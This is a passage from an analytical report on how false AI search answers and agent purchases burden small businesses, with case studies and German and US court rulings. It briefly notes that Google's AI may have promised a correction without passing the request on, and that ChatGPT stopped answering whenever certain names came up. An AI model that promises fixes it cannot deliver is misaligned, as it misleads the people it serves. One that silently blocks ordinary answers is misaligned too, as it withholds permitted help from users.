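Herrfort started an online campaign to deny the rumour. Customers still emailed, phoned and came in to ask about it, and her staff told them one at a time that the restaurant was staying open. She then typed into Google's AI search bar, "I would like this fixed please." The reply contained an acknowledgement that the error could do harm and a promise to correct it.

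PPC Land credits this request with solving the problem. If so, the correction took no more than about five days and would be one of the quicker ones on record. But the request may not have been the cause. A language model can write a promise to fix an error without passing the message to anyone who could do it, and Herrfort received no reference number that would let her check. Google may have refreshed the answer anyway, or someone there may have acted after CBC News called.

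Google told CBC News that the vast majority of overviews are accurate and helpful, and that errors can occur where there is an "absence of high quality information on the web". Herrfort pointed out that neither her website nor her Facebook page mentioned closing. Both statements can be true, because a business that is staying open rarely publishes a notice saying so. But it would be odd to require a bakery to publish one, since it can't deny in advance every false claim a search engine might show about it.

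Herrfort did not put a figure on her losses. As a hypothetical example, if 100 people asked about the closure and each conversation took two minutes, her staff would have spent three hours and twenty minutes on it, or about $77 at $23 an hour. Any visitors who changed their August plans probably cost her more, but she has no way to count them. Either loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. Two Munich publishers did win an injunction over false overviews in May 2026, but Google is appealing, according to *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026).

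Stefanina's Pizzeria in Wentzville, Missouri, had the opposite problem, because Google made its offers sound better than they were. In August 2025, customers arrived expecting discounts and dishes that the family-owned restaurant had never offered. One overview listed a large pizza at the price of a small one. *Small Business Battles Google AI After Customers Demand Nonexistent Discounts* (Hartzer, 2025), a marketing consultant's summary of a report by the local television station KMOV, describes tense moments between staff and diners.

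The owners warned their customers and, as far as the report shows, did not contact Google. "Please do not use Google AI to find out our specials," they wrote on social media, and directed people to the restaurant's website and Facebook page. Google had not replied to KMOV when the station ran its story, and Hartzer doesn't say whether or when the false offers disappeared.

Eva Gannon, a member of the family, said that a small business "can't honor a Google AI special". If a large pizza costs $22 and a small one $14, selling the large at the small price costs the restaurant $8 each time. Refusing means a waiter has to argue with a customer who has a screenshot. Google's answer reportedly carried a note that the restaurant might not honour its specials. The note may have protected Google from complaints, but it also gave customers a reason to ask the restaurant.

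### Building what the answer promised

Soundslice, a small company that makes software for learning music, added a feature after ChatGPT falsely told people that it already existed. The company's website can scan a photograph of sheet music and play it back. In 2025 Adrian Holovaty, one of the founders, noticed screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the scanner's error logs. They contained guitar tablature typed in plain text, a format the scanner had never supported. The uploads puzzled him for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and found that it was sending people to Soundslice to hear this kind of tablature.

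Holovaty described the episode on his blog in July 2025. The company considered posting notices contradicting ChatGPT, but decided to build the missing feature. He was glad to help the new users, but felt that ChatGPT's answers had forced the decision and wondered whether a company should develop features in response to misinformation.

ChatGPT had brought Soundslice a steady stream of people who wanted something it could plausibly sell, so the error was partly a benefit, a kind of free market research. But the company also had to pay for unplanned programming. Making the false answer true works for software because the developer builds the feature once and every later visitor can use it. The same approach would require Stefanina's to give up $8 on each pizza, and a restaurant with a false closing date to close.

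Sometimes misled customers contact a business that the false text wasn't about. In January 2026, news organizations reported that travellers were arriving in Weldborough, a tiny settlement in Tasmania, to look for hot springs that don't exist. They had read about the springs in an AI-written article on a tour company's website. Kristy Probert, who owns the local hotel, was answering phone calls about the springs and explaining the mistake to people who had already made the drive.

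The Weldborough article was easier to correct than an engine's answer because it was an ordinary web page, which the tour company could identify and take down. Like Anna Mae's, the hotel still spent staff time on other people's confusion, though visitors who stayed for a drink may have partly made up for it. The travellers lost the most, because they paid for the journey.

### When the engine telephones

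Google's automated calls to US businesses about prices and availability should prevent some of the errors described above. A shop that changes its prices every week would rather answer a call than have Google repeat an old figure.

The shop spends no extra staff time if the customer would have telephoned anyway. But Google's service can contact several businesses about one request and give the searcher a comparison. If it calls five dog groomers about the same poodle and each call takes three minutes, the groomers spend 15 minutes between them, and four of them get no customer. Someone making the calls personally might have stopped after two to save time.

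A groomer who works alone has to stop work to answer one of Google's automated calls, while a chain can send the call to a receptionist. Google identifies the calls as automated and lets firms refuse them through their Business Profile, but a firm that refuses may be missing from the comparison. No published study seems to have measured how many of these calls small firms receive or how many lead to a sale.

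### When the engine places an order

Amazon began testing "Buy for Me" in April 2025. A shopper in the Amazon app sees a product from another company's website and asks Amazon to buy it. Amazon's software then fills in the order on that website with the shopper's name, address and payment details. The shop receives what looks like an ordinary online order, but the customer may never have seen its website.

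Around the new year, owners of small online shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking them. One of them, Angie Chua, who runs the California stationery business Bobo Design Studio, discovered the listings when orders arrived from unfamiliar Amazon email addresses. Other owners said that Amazon was offering items they had sold out of or did not stock. Restaurants had made similar complaints about delivery apps some years earlier.

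Amazon replied that the programme helps shoppers find products Amazon doesn't sell and brings extra sales to small businesses. It charges the shops no commission, and it said it would promptly remove any business that asked by email. A shop with correct listings and enough stock may benefit. But a shop that receives an order for a sold-out notebook has to write to the customer and issue a refund, and may also get a bad review.

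Under Amazon's terms for the service, the shop handles delivery, returns and customer questions. OpenAI's checkout inside ChatGPT, introduced in September 2025, and Google's common standard for AI purchases, announced in January 2026, similarly kept the shop as the "merchant of record", the business that legally makes the sale and takes the payment. That business normally handles refunds, and it loses the money if the customer disputes the charge.

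In a chargeback, a customer disputes a card payment and asks the bank that issued the card to reverse it. The bank takes the money back through the card network, and the shop's payment company usually charges the shop a fee. The shop can contest the reversal by sending evidence, such as proof of delivery or the product description.

Suppose an AI agent tells a customer that a $60 scarf is wool, although the shop's page correctly describes it as acrylic. The customer buys it, then sends it back. The shop refunds the $60, pays $8 for return postage and can resell the scarf, so it loses $8 and some time. If the customer instead keeps the scarf and successfully disputes the charge with their bank, the shop loses the scarf, the $60 and a fee of perhaps $15. The shop's best evidence in the dispute is its accurate product page, but the customer can truthfully say they never opened it.

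The shop benefits from being the merchant of record because it keeps its direct relationship with the buyer, sets its own returns policy and can often refuse a suspicious order. It is also the only party that can take the scarf back. These are reasons for the shop to process the return, but they don't explain why it should pay for a return that the agent's description caused. The shop could in theory claim that cost from the agent's operator, but it won't do so for $8.

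### Who absorbed each cost

| Case | Monitoring | Correction | Customer handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf River | Staff asked customers why they had cancelled, then ran repeated searches | Feedback to Google, letters to customers, a lawsuit | The firm lost contracts and tried to reassure buyers |
| Anna Mae's | Someone sent the owner a screenshot | The owner's campaign and her request to Google | Staff answered calls, emails and visitors |
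| Stefanina's | Diners asked for the offers | A public post by the owners | Staff refused the offers and faced the complaints |
| Soundslice | A founder read error logs | None; the company built the feature | The company paid for the programming |
| Weldborough | Travellers asked for the springs | The tour company removed its article | The hotel lost time and travellers lost a trip |
| "Buy for Me" | Unexpected orders arrived | The shop emailed Amazon to leave | The shop dealt with orders it could not fill |

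None of these businesses seems to have found its error by routinely checking what AI systems wrote about it. Customers found the errors after being misled by them. The businesses had spent almost nothing on monitoring beforehand, which fits the worked example, where monitoring costs an owner more than it saves.

Errors were easy to correct when somebody controlled the faulty text. The Tasmanian tour company could delete its article, and Amazon could remove a listing. Wolf River's problem was harder to fix because Google composed a new answer for each search, so reporting one answer did not reliably change the next. The engines' operators bore some costs, including Google's legal fees and whatever it spent on fixes, but the work of dealing with misled customers fell almost entirely on the businesses and the customers themselves.

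### Which cases become known

Case reports can't show how often AI answers harm small firms, because readers can't tell from them what share of harmful errors gets reported. A false answer becomes a case report only if a customer tells the firm, the firm complains in public and a journalist covers the complaint. Ten published cases would imply about 80 harmful errors if each of those steps happens half the time, but about 10,000 if each happens one time in ten.

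Whether a business hears about an error also depends on the kind of error. Stefanina's heard about the invented discounts because they brought people to the counter. Anna Mae's heard about its closing date partly because the date was still two weeks away. If the overview had said the restaurant was already closed, fewer people would have come in to ask. Wolf River's salespeople could call a lost customer and ask why, which a bakery can't do. Published cases therefore probably underrepresent errors that cost small producers sales without prompting a complaint.

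These reports may also make correction look harder than it usually is. An owner who reports a wrong telephone number and sees it fixed the next morning is unlikely to make the television news. A plumber who gets a job because ChatGPT recommended the firm is also unlikely to be reported on, unless someone asks the customer how they found it. Lawsuits are an even narrower sample. The Star counted at least six American defamation cases over AI-written text in two years, and several of the plaintiffs were public personalities, not businesses.

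Surveys don't yet show how often false AI answers harm businesses. PPC Land cites research by NP Digital, a marketing agency, in which 25% of users had encountered errors in AI Overviews. That figure covers all subjects, and it counts people who noticed a mistake, not firms that lost money from one. Empirank's audit of recommended firms is a better starting point for estimating the frequency.

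## Court rulings on who must check an AI answer

Some German courts now hold Google responsible for false AI answers, partly because the company could have checked those answers against their sources. US courts have not settled whether a firm can win a similar case. Most of the German claimants who won had faced serious accusations such as fraud, so a bakery may have no claim in either country if an AI answer gives the wrong closing time.

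### The Munich publishers

On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled largely in favour of a publishing house with 12 brands and one of its subsidiaries. When someone typed the name of the group's online shop, Verlagshaus24, into Google, the search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". In January, people who accepted the suggestion could get an AI Overview that began with "yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. The overviews accused the shop of luring customers into subscriptions, changing its name to avoid identification and ignoring letters. They also linked it to two companies it had no connection to. Both versions of the overview cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

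The publishers tried to get the text changed before they went to court.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 and 26 January | Searches produce two versions of the false overview |
| 2 February | The publishers' lawyer sends Google a letter and an email demanding that it stop. Google replies that it cannot process complaints sent to that email address and points to a web form, which the lawyer then uses |
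| 10 February | A new search produces a similar false text |
| 24 February | Google asks for more information |
| 23 April | The court hears the case |
| 28 May | The court grants most of the injunction |

Even with a lawyer, the publishers waited 22 days for a reply to their complaint, and the reply was a question. At some point before the judgment, the overview changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that came up in similar contexts. Google attributed the change to machine learning and argued that the dispute was over. The court disagreed because Google had not given a binding promise, backed by a penalty, to keep the old claims from coming back.

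Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the injunction. The state would collect that money, and the publishers received no damages. Google has to pay 80% of the costs.

### The earlier rules for search engines

Under German law, the victim of a false and damaging statement can demand that whoever is responsible stop, without having to prove fault. The law distinguishes direct interferers, who cause the harm by their own conduct, from indirect interferers, who contribute to harm caused by someone else. Courts had usually treated search engines as indirect interferers, which did not have to act until they received a complaint, an arrangement known as notice-and-takedown.

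The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on autocomplete in 2013. A company and its founder had complained that Google suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" beside the founder's name. The court found Google responsible in principle because its own program had combined the words. But Google had to check a suggestion only after learning that it might violate someone's rights.

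In 2018 the same court gave search engines more protection for their ordinary results. It reasoned that people could not make sense of the internet without search engines, and that a duty to check every page in advance would threaten the search engines' existence. A search engine also has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists, so it can't easily investigate a dispute. The court therefore required a search engine to act only after it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance.

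In Munich, Google relied on both rulings. It argued that an AI Overview merely displays other people's information, and that the publishers had not shown an obvious violation. Google said it could not know whether the publishers had ties to the two other companies, although its overviews had presented those ties as fact.

### Why the Munich court expected Google to check

Munich Regional Court I (2026) decided that the overviews were Google's "own content" (English translation). They answered the question in new wording, arranged the material under their own headings and gave advice. More importantly, they made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court treated Google as a direct interferer because it had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms.

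This removed one of the main reasons for the 2018 rule. Google can check whether an overview matches a website by comparing the two texts, without contacting the website's author. In this case, a comparison would have shown that no source connected the publishers with the other companies.

Such a comparison would also catch an answer that left out a bakery's "April to September", if the checker read the whole page, but it would miss an old price that the engine copied correctly from a food blog.

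For claims that seriously damage a reputation, the court required Google to show that they were true, not just that they matched its sources. Google pointed to bad customer reviews, but the court replied that review sites do not check what their users write. The court thought a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency did less damage, so the publishers had to show that it was false. They lost on that claim because their sworn statement did not cover it. If an AI answer gave the wrong closing time for a bakery, the baker would probably also have to prove the correct one.

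Google's lawyers also argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that under German press law, a newspaper is responsible for a front-page statement that readers can understand on its own, even if the article inside tells them more. An overview likewise gives a complete answer, and the court saw nothing in this one to suggest that it might be unreliable. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. In the traffic experiments, people seldom clicked on cited links, which supports the court's view of readers.

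Google wanted its duty to cover only obvious violations. The court thought this would leave some victims with nobody to sue. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims. If Google also had no duty until a falsehood was obvious, a claim that took some investigation to disprove could stay online. This reasoning suits small firms, because few errors about them, such as a false claim that a village bakery has closed, are obvious to an outsider.

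The court left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained by email and through the web form. It suggested that a duty to check might begin only with a complaint. Headlines about direct liability can obscure this open question. If the duty starts with a complaint, the firm has to find the error before Google has to investigate and correct it.

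### The Berlin perfume case

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a claim by a seller of branded perfumes that Google had infringed its trademarks and engaged in unfair competition. The claim was about answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode. When users asked for "scent twins", which are cheaper imitations of well-known perfumes, the answers named some and linked to their sellers.

Under EU trademark law, a company infringes a mark only if it controls how the mark is used and uses it in its own commercial communication. The Berlin court found that Google did neither. It held that a reasonably attentive user recognizes an AI answer as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create its own content. The court also found that Google did not steer the answer, whose content depended on which third-party information matched the query. The unfair competition claim failed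 because Google does not sell perfume and earns nothing from the links inside the AI text.

SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, argues that they need not conflict. The perfume answers stayed close to the linked pages, while the Munich overviews added accusations that were not in the sources. The legal questions also differed, since the Berlin court did not have to decide whether Google was responsible for a false statement.

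That explains the different outcomes, but the courts also disagreed about readers and about how the service works. The Munich judges thought that only Google could influence the AI's algorithms, while the Berlin judges found that it had no decisive influence on the result. Google can quote the Berlin findings in a defamation case, though a judge might reply that trademark law addresses a narrower question. The perfume company also told the court that its case was not about any failure by Google to act after a complaint, so the ruling does not address that.

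The Berlin ruling matters most to a bakery when an answer is accurate but unwelcome. If a customer asks for somewhere cheaper and the engine correctly names a rival, the bakery probably has no claim. That seems reasonable, because guidebooks and neighbours have long given such advice.

### The appeal and the later ruling in Aachen

Google said it would appeal against the Munich judgment, according to a 3 July article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). No decision on an appeal seems to have appeared since. In July, Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker *Germany* listed the injunction as in force.

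The appeal may not produce a national rule. The Munich and Berlin cases were both applications for interim injunctions, which cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice under German procedure. That court could rule on the Munich dispute only if the parties litigated it again in full proceedings.

Another case may reach the Federal Court of Justice first. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno describes a May 2026 ruling in which the higher regional court in Hamm based a similar responsibility on unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to that court. He also cites a September 2025 Hamburg decision about a claim that a chatbot invented. Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the same answer, but he doesn't discuss the Berlin judgment.

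In September 2025, a Frankfurt court considered AI Overviews in a surgeon's case against Google. It accepted that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, this would let companies use competition law against false AI text. But PPC Land reports that the surgeon lost because the overview was not false.

The most recent German ruling concerns a doctor rather than a firm. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an order that a regional court in Aachen issued on 24 September 2026. On 28 August, a colleague told the doctor about an answer in Google's AI Mode that attributed to him a suspension from work, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits. These all concerned another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter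 on 15 September did not help either.

The Aachen court followed Munich and barred Google from repeating three versions of the text. It said Google could easily have checked the answer by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have identified the statements as false. Such a check might cost a few cents, but it would be less reliable as a general rule because a language model may simply accept any objection. A shop could then get well-founded complaints against it deleted by objecting to them. In the doctor's case, the judges had better evidence, including his sworn statement and their own knowledge that the criminal case had involved someone else.

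The doctor got his order 27 days after learning of the error, while the publishers waited about four months. Google had received complaints before both rulings, and the Aachen court cited Google's knowledge of the facts as one reason for holding it responsible. Neither ruling required Google to look for errors that nobody had reported.

### Whether Section 230 protects AI answers in the United States

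Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, protects online services from most lawsuits over what other people write. A court may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A firm suing over an AI answer therefore has to argue that the engine's operator helped create the false part.

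The Supreme Court has never decided whether Section 230 protects text that an operator's own AI composes. During a 2023 hearing about YouTube recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the law, but the Court decided that case without interpreting it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the politicians who wrote the law, have also said that it should not cover generative AI, though their opinion doesn't bind courts.

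An older case about a search snippet helps Google. A legal publication had listed a case about indecency with a child directly before an unrelated case brought by Colin O'Kroley. Google's automated extract ran the two entries together, putting his name beside the offence. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, which had made only routine automated changes to someone else's text. The snippet looks much like entity conflation in an AI answer, but it contained only the publication's words, with an ellipsis marking the gap, whereas an AI Overview is newly written text.

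A 2008 ruling about the flat-sharing website Roommates.com helps the firms. In it, a federal appeals court held that a service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes content unlawful. The judges gave the example of an editor who turns an innocent message into a libel by deleting the word "not".

On this reasoning, the operator's protection would depend on the kind of error. The operator has the strongest claim to protection when its engine accurately repeats a blogger's false accusation, because the blogger supplied it, and the weakest when the engine invents a lawsuit, because the statement has no other author. Answers that drop a condition or merge two firms fall in between, and there the operator could cite the snippet case and the firm could cite Roommates.com. The Munich judges made a similar distinction when they gave the most weight to the claims that no source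 contained.

### Fault, disclaimers and harmless-looking errors

Even without Section 230, a US firm would have to prove defamation, which normally requires a false factual statement that harms its reputation. Since 1974 the Supreme Court has also required private claimants, which would usually include a local bakery, to show at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Public figures must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. German claimants can get an injunction without proving fault, so the fault requirement makes the American route harder.

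Reasonable care is hard to define for a system that answers millions of questions. In May 2025 a Georgia court dismissed the radio host Mark Walters's claim against OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The court found no evidence of negligence and noted OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them. It declined to treat releasing a system that can make mistakes as careless in itself. A claimant may do better by identifying a specific precaution the operator failed to take, such as comparing the answer with its sources.

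A complaint can make fault easier to prove. The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in 2023 that an AI company could be acting recklessly if it learns of a specific false claim and takes no reasonable steps to block it. Wolf River Electric can cite its reports to Google as evidence that Google knew, but a bakery that never saw the false answer would have no report to cite.

Disclaimers also counted against Walters. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could be wrong and told him that it couldn't open the link he gave it. He had other information about the lawsuit and soon realized the accusation was false. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. It also found that Walters had suffered no damage, because the journalist published nothing.

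Someone looking up a bakery has usually had no such exchange with the engine and has no court papers to check the answer against. The Walters ruling therefore applies less to AI Overviews than it may seem to, and a trial court's decision does not bind courts elsewhere. If a short warning defeated every claim, operators could avoid liability by adding one line, even though experiments suggest that general warnings do little to help people detect errors. The Munich court did not have to decide the effect of a prominent warning, because it found none in the overview.

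A business owner who opens an account to check what a search engine writes about the firm may give up the right to a trial by accepting the operator's terms of use. Jeffery Battle, a US businessman, sued Microsoft after its Bing search engine confused him with a convicted terrorist with a nearly identical name. In 2024 a federal court sent the dispute to private arbitration because Battle had accepted Microsoft's terms.

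In an earlier case, the US Supreme Court upheld a $350,000 jury award to a small firm over a false credit report. In 1976 the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a Vermont contractor, had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old employee had confused the firm with one of its former workers. The agency sent out a correction but refused to name the subscribers. The Court ruled in 1985 that the contractor did not have to prove the agency had lied or been reckless. It treated the credit report as a private matter. An AI answer also goes to one reader at a time, but anyone can ask for it, so courts might treat it differently.

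Defamation law still doesn't cover most of the errors found in the accuracy audits. Few people would think less of a bakery because an AI answer said it closed at one o'clock instead of two. US law has a separate claim, usually called injurious falsehood, for false statements that harm a business without harming its reputation. The claimant generally has to prove a specific financial loss and show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless. A bakery would struggle to prove the loss because it can seldom identify the customers who stayed away. In Empirank's audit, only five of the roughly 20 firms with a wrong claim had a severe error. Even if all five could sue, the other three-quarters of those firms would probably have no useful claim.

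### What a lawsuit costs a small firm

German courts and lawyers charge according to the value of a dispute, and the loser normally pays for both sides. The Berlin court set the value of the perfume case at €150,000. A rough calculation from the statutory scales puts the loser's bill at about €15,000 for a dispute of that value and about €4,000 for one worth €10,000.

Suppose a bakery would lose €1,000 if an error stayed online, and a lawsuit valued at €10,000 would remove it in time. Winning would save the bakery €1,000 and recover its legal costs, while losing would cost it €4,000, so it would need an 80% chance of winning to break even. The threshold would often be higher, because even a mostly successful plaintiff may have to pay some of the costs. The Munich publishers won most of their case and still had to pay a fifth of the court fees.

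In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyer, even if it wins. Small claims courts are cheaper, but some states, including Texas, don't let them hear defamation cases. In many states, a claimant who loses early in a case about speech may also have to pay the defendant's lawyers. A firm like Wolf River, which claims losses in the millions and employs a lawyer, can accept these risks, but suing over a $1,000 error would make no sense for most bakeries.

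Small firms might still benefit from lawsuits by larger ones. In the worked example, the operator would start checking answers once errors cost it an average of $25 each. A single case that cost it $15,000 would bring the average to $25 across 600 errors. But after rulings like those in Munich and Aachen, the operator can avoid most lawsuits by handling complaints properly, without checking answers in advance. Pfitzer similarly advises companies with AI chatbots to have a working process for reviewing and deleting disputed statements. Better complaint handling would help a firm only if it monitors answers and finds the error.

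### Proving what the engine displayed

A claimant must also prove that the false answer appeared. As the Berlin court noted, Google's systems write a new text for each query, so nobody can reliably reproduce an earlier one. Pfitzer advises people to save screenshots with the search term, date and time. The Munich publishers had emails with the overviews attached and a printout of a full results page, and the court accepted this evidence although Google would not confirm that it had displayed the text.

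Screenshots work well for people who find the error themselves. But a customer who reads that a bakery has closed has no reason to save the page, and the baker may get a correct answer to the same question an hour later. A screenshot also can't show how many other people saw the false answer. The operator may have records that show this, much as Dun & Bradstreet knew which subscribers had received its report. American claimants can demand such records during a lawsuit, but German procedure gives them far less access.

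The Munich court found that a changed answer did not remove the risk of repetition, so a firm needs to catch a false claim only once to get an injunction. The injunction can reduce the cost of correction, but the firm still has to pay for monitoring, because it can enforce the injunction only if it notices that the claim has returned. German injunctions generally cover a reworded statement with the same meaning, but the parties may disagree about whether a new answer qualifies.

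### Whether engines would stop naming small firms

An operator that must pay for errors might leave little-known firms out of its answers if, as in the earlier example, they bring in less revenue than it expects to pay in liability. Google argued more broadly in Munich that liability would make AI in search impossible. The court rejected this argument because Google had offered no evidence for it.

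The facts of the Munich case suggest a less drastic response. Google's later overview still mentioned the publisher but included a warning not to confuse it with the dubious company. This is better for the publisher than silence, because a customer who has heard the rumour learns that it concerns someone else. But a group with 12 brands has plenty of material online, and such a warning may be harder to generate for a bakery with a one-page website.

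An example of the feared outcome came in late 2024, when users discovered that ChatGPT stopped responding when an answer would have included certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Blocking a name costs little and keeps ChatGPT from repeating the libel, but it also affects everyone else with that name. If an engine blocked the name of Anna Mae's Bakery in Ontario, the bakery of the same name in Illinois would disappear from its answers too.

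The risk that an operator will leave firms out of its AI answers depends on when liability begins. If the operator must pay for every error, even unreported ones, it has a reason to avoid naming any firm that brings in little revenue. If it is liable only after a complaint, it can keep naming these firms until one objects, but it may then find it cheaper to block that firm's name than to correct the answer. A court could discourage blocking by accepting a reasonable correction as enough, so that an operator that had fixed the firm's entry would not have to pay for the next unforeseen mistake.

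## Earlier disputes over search engines and listing services

Firms complained about false listings on search engines and apps long before AI answers existed. In most of the disputes below, the firm bore the cost for years, and the platform's usual solution was for the firm to sign up for a service, often a paid one. Regulators eventually changed how some platforms behaved, but the money they collected went to customers or the government.

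### A restaurant listed as closed at weekends

The Serbian Crown, a restaurant in Great Falls, Virginia, had been open since 1979 when a customer telephoned on 6 April 2012 to ask about its closing days. Google's listing showed it as closed on Saturdays, Sundays and Mondays, although it had always opened on those days. According to The Serbian Crown's *Complaint for Legal and Equitable Relief* (2014), the restaurant repeatedly tried and failed to get Google to change the hours. In June 2012 Google replied that the restaurant could avoid such problems by "claiming" its listing. The restaurant understood this to mean accepting a user agreement that let Google use and alter anything it submitted. It eventually paid an internet marketing consultant to correct the hours, and in April 2013 it closed permanently.

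The owner sued Google for $1 million. ITPro's *Restaurant owner sues Google for Maps hack* reports his claim that business on those three days had fallen by 75%. If those days normally brought in half the restaurant's sales, it would have lost more than a third of its revenue, which few restaurants could survive. But no court tested the figure, and restaurants close for many reasons. This one stayed open for a year after the owner found the error. He didn't know how long the wrong hours had been online, so nobody can say how much of the loss they caused.

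It is also unclear who entered the hours. ITPro reports that a hacker changed them, while the restaurant's lawyer blamed Google or someone working for it. In *The Serbian Crown, Virginia, Inc. v. Google, Inc* (2014), a federal court in Virginia dismissed the suit and ruled that rewriting the claim would be futile. The judge gave his reasons only in the courtroom, so the written order doesn't show whether Section 230 decided the case.

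The restaurant's lawyer argued that almost every other directory had the right days, so even a simple program that compared listings would have shown Google's to be the "outlier". This argument resembles the Munich court's reasoning about AI Overviews. Such a check would cost little, and Google was well placed to make it.

But the owner could have found the error by looking up his own restaurant. Search Engine Roundtable's *Don't Let Your Competitors Close You Down On Google Maps* (2014) advised owners to check their listings periodically, and noted that the site had been discussing false closures for over five years. Checking for two minutes a month costs about $9 a year if an hour is worth $23, so the owner may well have been able to notice the error at the lowest cost. Once he had reported it, though, only Google could correct it at almost no cost, and the restaurant's strongest complaint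 is about the weeks or months after his report.

### Locksmiths who said they had to advertise

People who are locked out usually call whichever locksmith seems closest. Dishonest firms exploit this by creating hundreds or thousands of websites with invented local addresses, and by using call centres with local phone numbers. Genuine locksmiths then have to compete with firms that may be far from the customer.

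Baldino's Lock & Key, a locksmith in the Washington area, sued Google in 2014 over alleged scam locksmith listings. A search of Google's directory that year produced 1,000 locksmiths in Virginia, of which 325 were listed as licensed, according to *230 defeats false advertising claim against search engines* (2015), on Tushnet's blog. Some of the other 675 may have been duplicates or out-of-date entries. The suit failed, according to *Search Engines Aren't Liable for Indexing 'Scam' Locksmith Listings* (2018), on Eric Goldman's blog. The trial court relied partly on Section 230, and the appeals court held that Google was not liable for what third parties did.

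Baldino's and other locksmiths filed another lawsuit, this time against Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. They claimed that the companies knew many listings were false and left them in place to sell ads. Genuine locksmiths, they argued, would have to buy ads to be seen among the fake ones, which would buy ads too.

Suppose a locksmith makes $40 on each job and loses 20 jobs a month to fake listings. If an ad click costs $10 and one click in three leads to a job, winning those 20 jobs back with ads costs $600 a month. The locksmith's profit on them drops from $800 to $200, and the search engine receives the difference. That revenue is the incentive in Hagiu and Jullien's model of search diversion.

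Nobody has proved that the search engines did this on purpose. In *Marshall's Locksmith Service Inc. v. Google, LLC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to assume that the locksmiths' factual claims were true, but it still ruled against them. Section 230 protected the search engines when they displayed the fake firms' websites, even though the locksmiths had told them the addresses were false, because notice does not turn someone else's statement into the search engine's own.

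The locksmiths' better argument was that the search engine invented map locations for fake firms. A fake firm's website might give no street address but mention the Washington area and list a phone number with the local 202 area code. The search engine would then place a pin at a particular spot in the city. The court disagreed that the search engine had invented the location, because the pin stayed within the area the fake firm had claimed and the software treated honest and dishonest firms alike.

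The judges did set a limit on this immunity. At the hearing, the search engines' lawyers suggested that the companies would be immune even if they made up locksmiths' addresses entirely. The court called this "remarkable" and rejected it. People suing over invented AI answers can now cite that passage.

After the lawsuit, the locksmiths still had to find and report the fake listings at their own expense and, if nothing happened, decide whether to advertise. Under German law, reporting a listing can oblige a search engine to act, but the locksmiths' reports created no such obligation.

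### Restaurants on an app they never joined

In 2019 Grubhub, a US food delivery company, began adding large numbers of unaffiliated listings to its app, meaning entries for restaurants that had not agreed to join. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, and the state of Illinois sued the company in December 2024. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) puts the number of these listings at more than 325,000 at its peak, over half of the restaurants on the app. Grubhub settled while denying wrongdoing, according to OPB's *Grubhub to pay $25M in deceptive practices settlement with Illinois attorney general* (2024). No court therefore tested the allegations, though many quote Grubhub's own documents.

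Grubhub got restaurants' hours, menus and prices from third-party sources and did not manually check them. When a diner ordered from an unaffiliated restaurant, the app passed the order to a driver, who had to phone the restaurant or use its website. The driver might discover that the restaurant was closed, had stopped serving the dish or charged a different price. Drivers paid with a Grubhub card when they picked up the food. If the card failed or the restaurant accepted only cash, the restaurant was not paid for a meal it had already cooked.

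Diners couldn't tell which restaurants had agreed to be on the app. When food arrived late or an order disappeared, they complained to the restaurant and left bad reviews on Google and Yelp. In early 2020, they also paid an average of $10.99 in fees per order when a restaurant had no contract with the app, compared with $3.87 to $5.56 when it had one.

Some restaurants may still have gained, because they received extra orders at full price and paid no commission. The table uses the commissions in the FTC's complaint and assumes that a restaurant makes $9 on a $30 order before commission.

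| | Commission | Profit left |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated listing | $0 | $9 |
| Contract, restaurant delivers | $4.50 to $6 | $3 to $4.50 |
| Contract, Grubhub delivers | $7.50 to $9 | $0 to $1.50 |

If such a restaurant gets 100 unaffiliated orders a year, 40 of them from people who would not otherwise have bought from it, it gains $360. It loses all of that if bad deliveries drive away two regular customers who each order 20 times a year. The FTC also alleges that Grubhub's advertisements for unaffiliated restaurants typically appeared above the restaurants' own listings on Google, so many of the orders probably came from people already looking for the restaurant.

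When restaurants asked Grubhub to remove them, customer service staff had to transfer them to the sales team, which warned that they could lose the business they had gained from the app. A marketing plan described the aim as getting restaurants "hooked on the incremental online business" and then negotiating a contract. Based on the figures in the table, a contract would take at least half of the profit on each order. One restaurant spent more than three years asking to be removed, while Grubhub removed another within three hours of hearing from a reporter about a forthcoming story.

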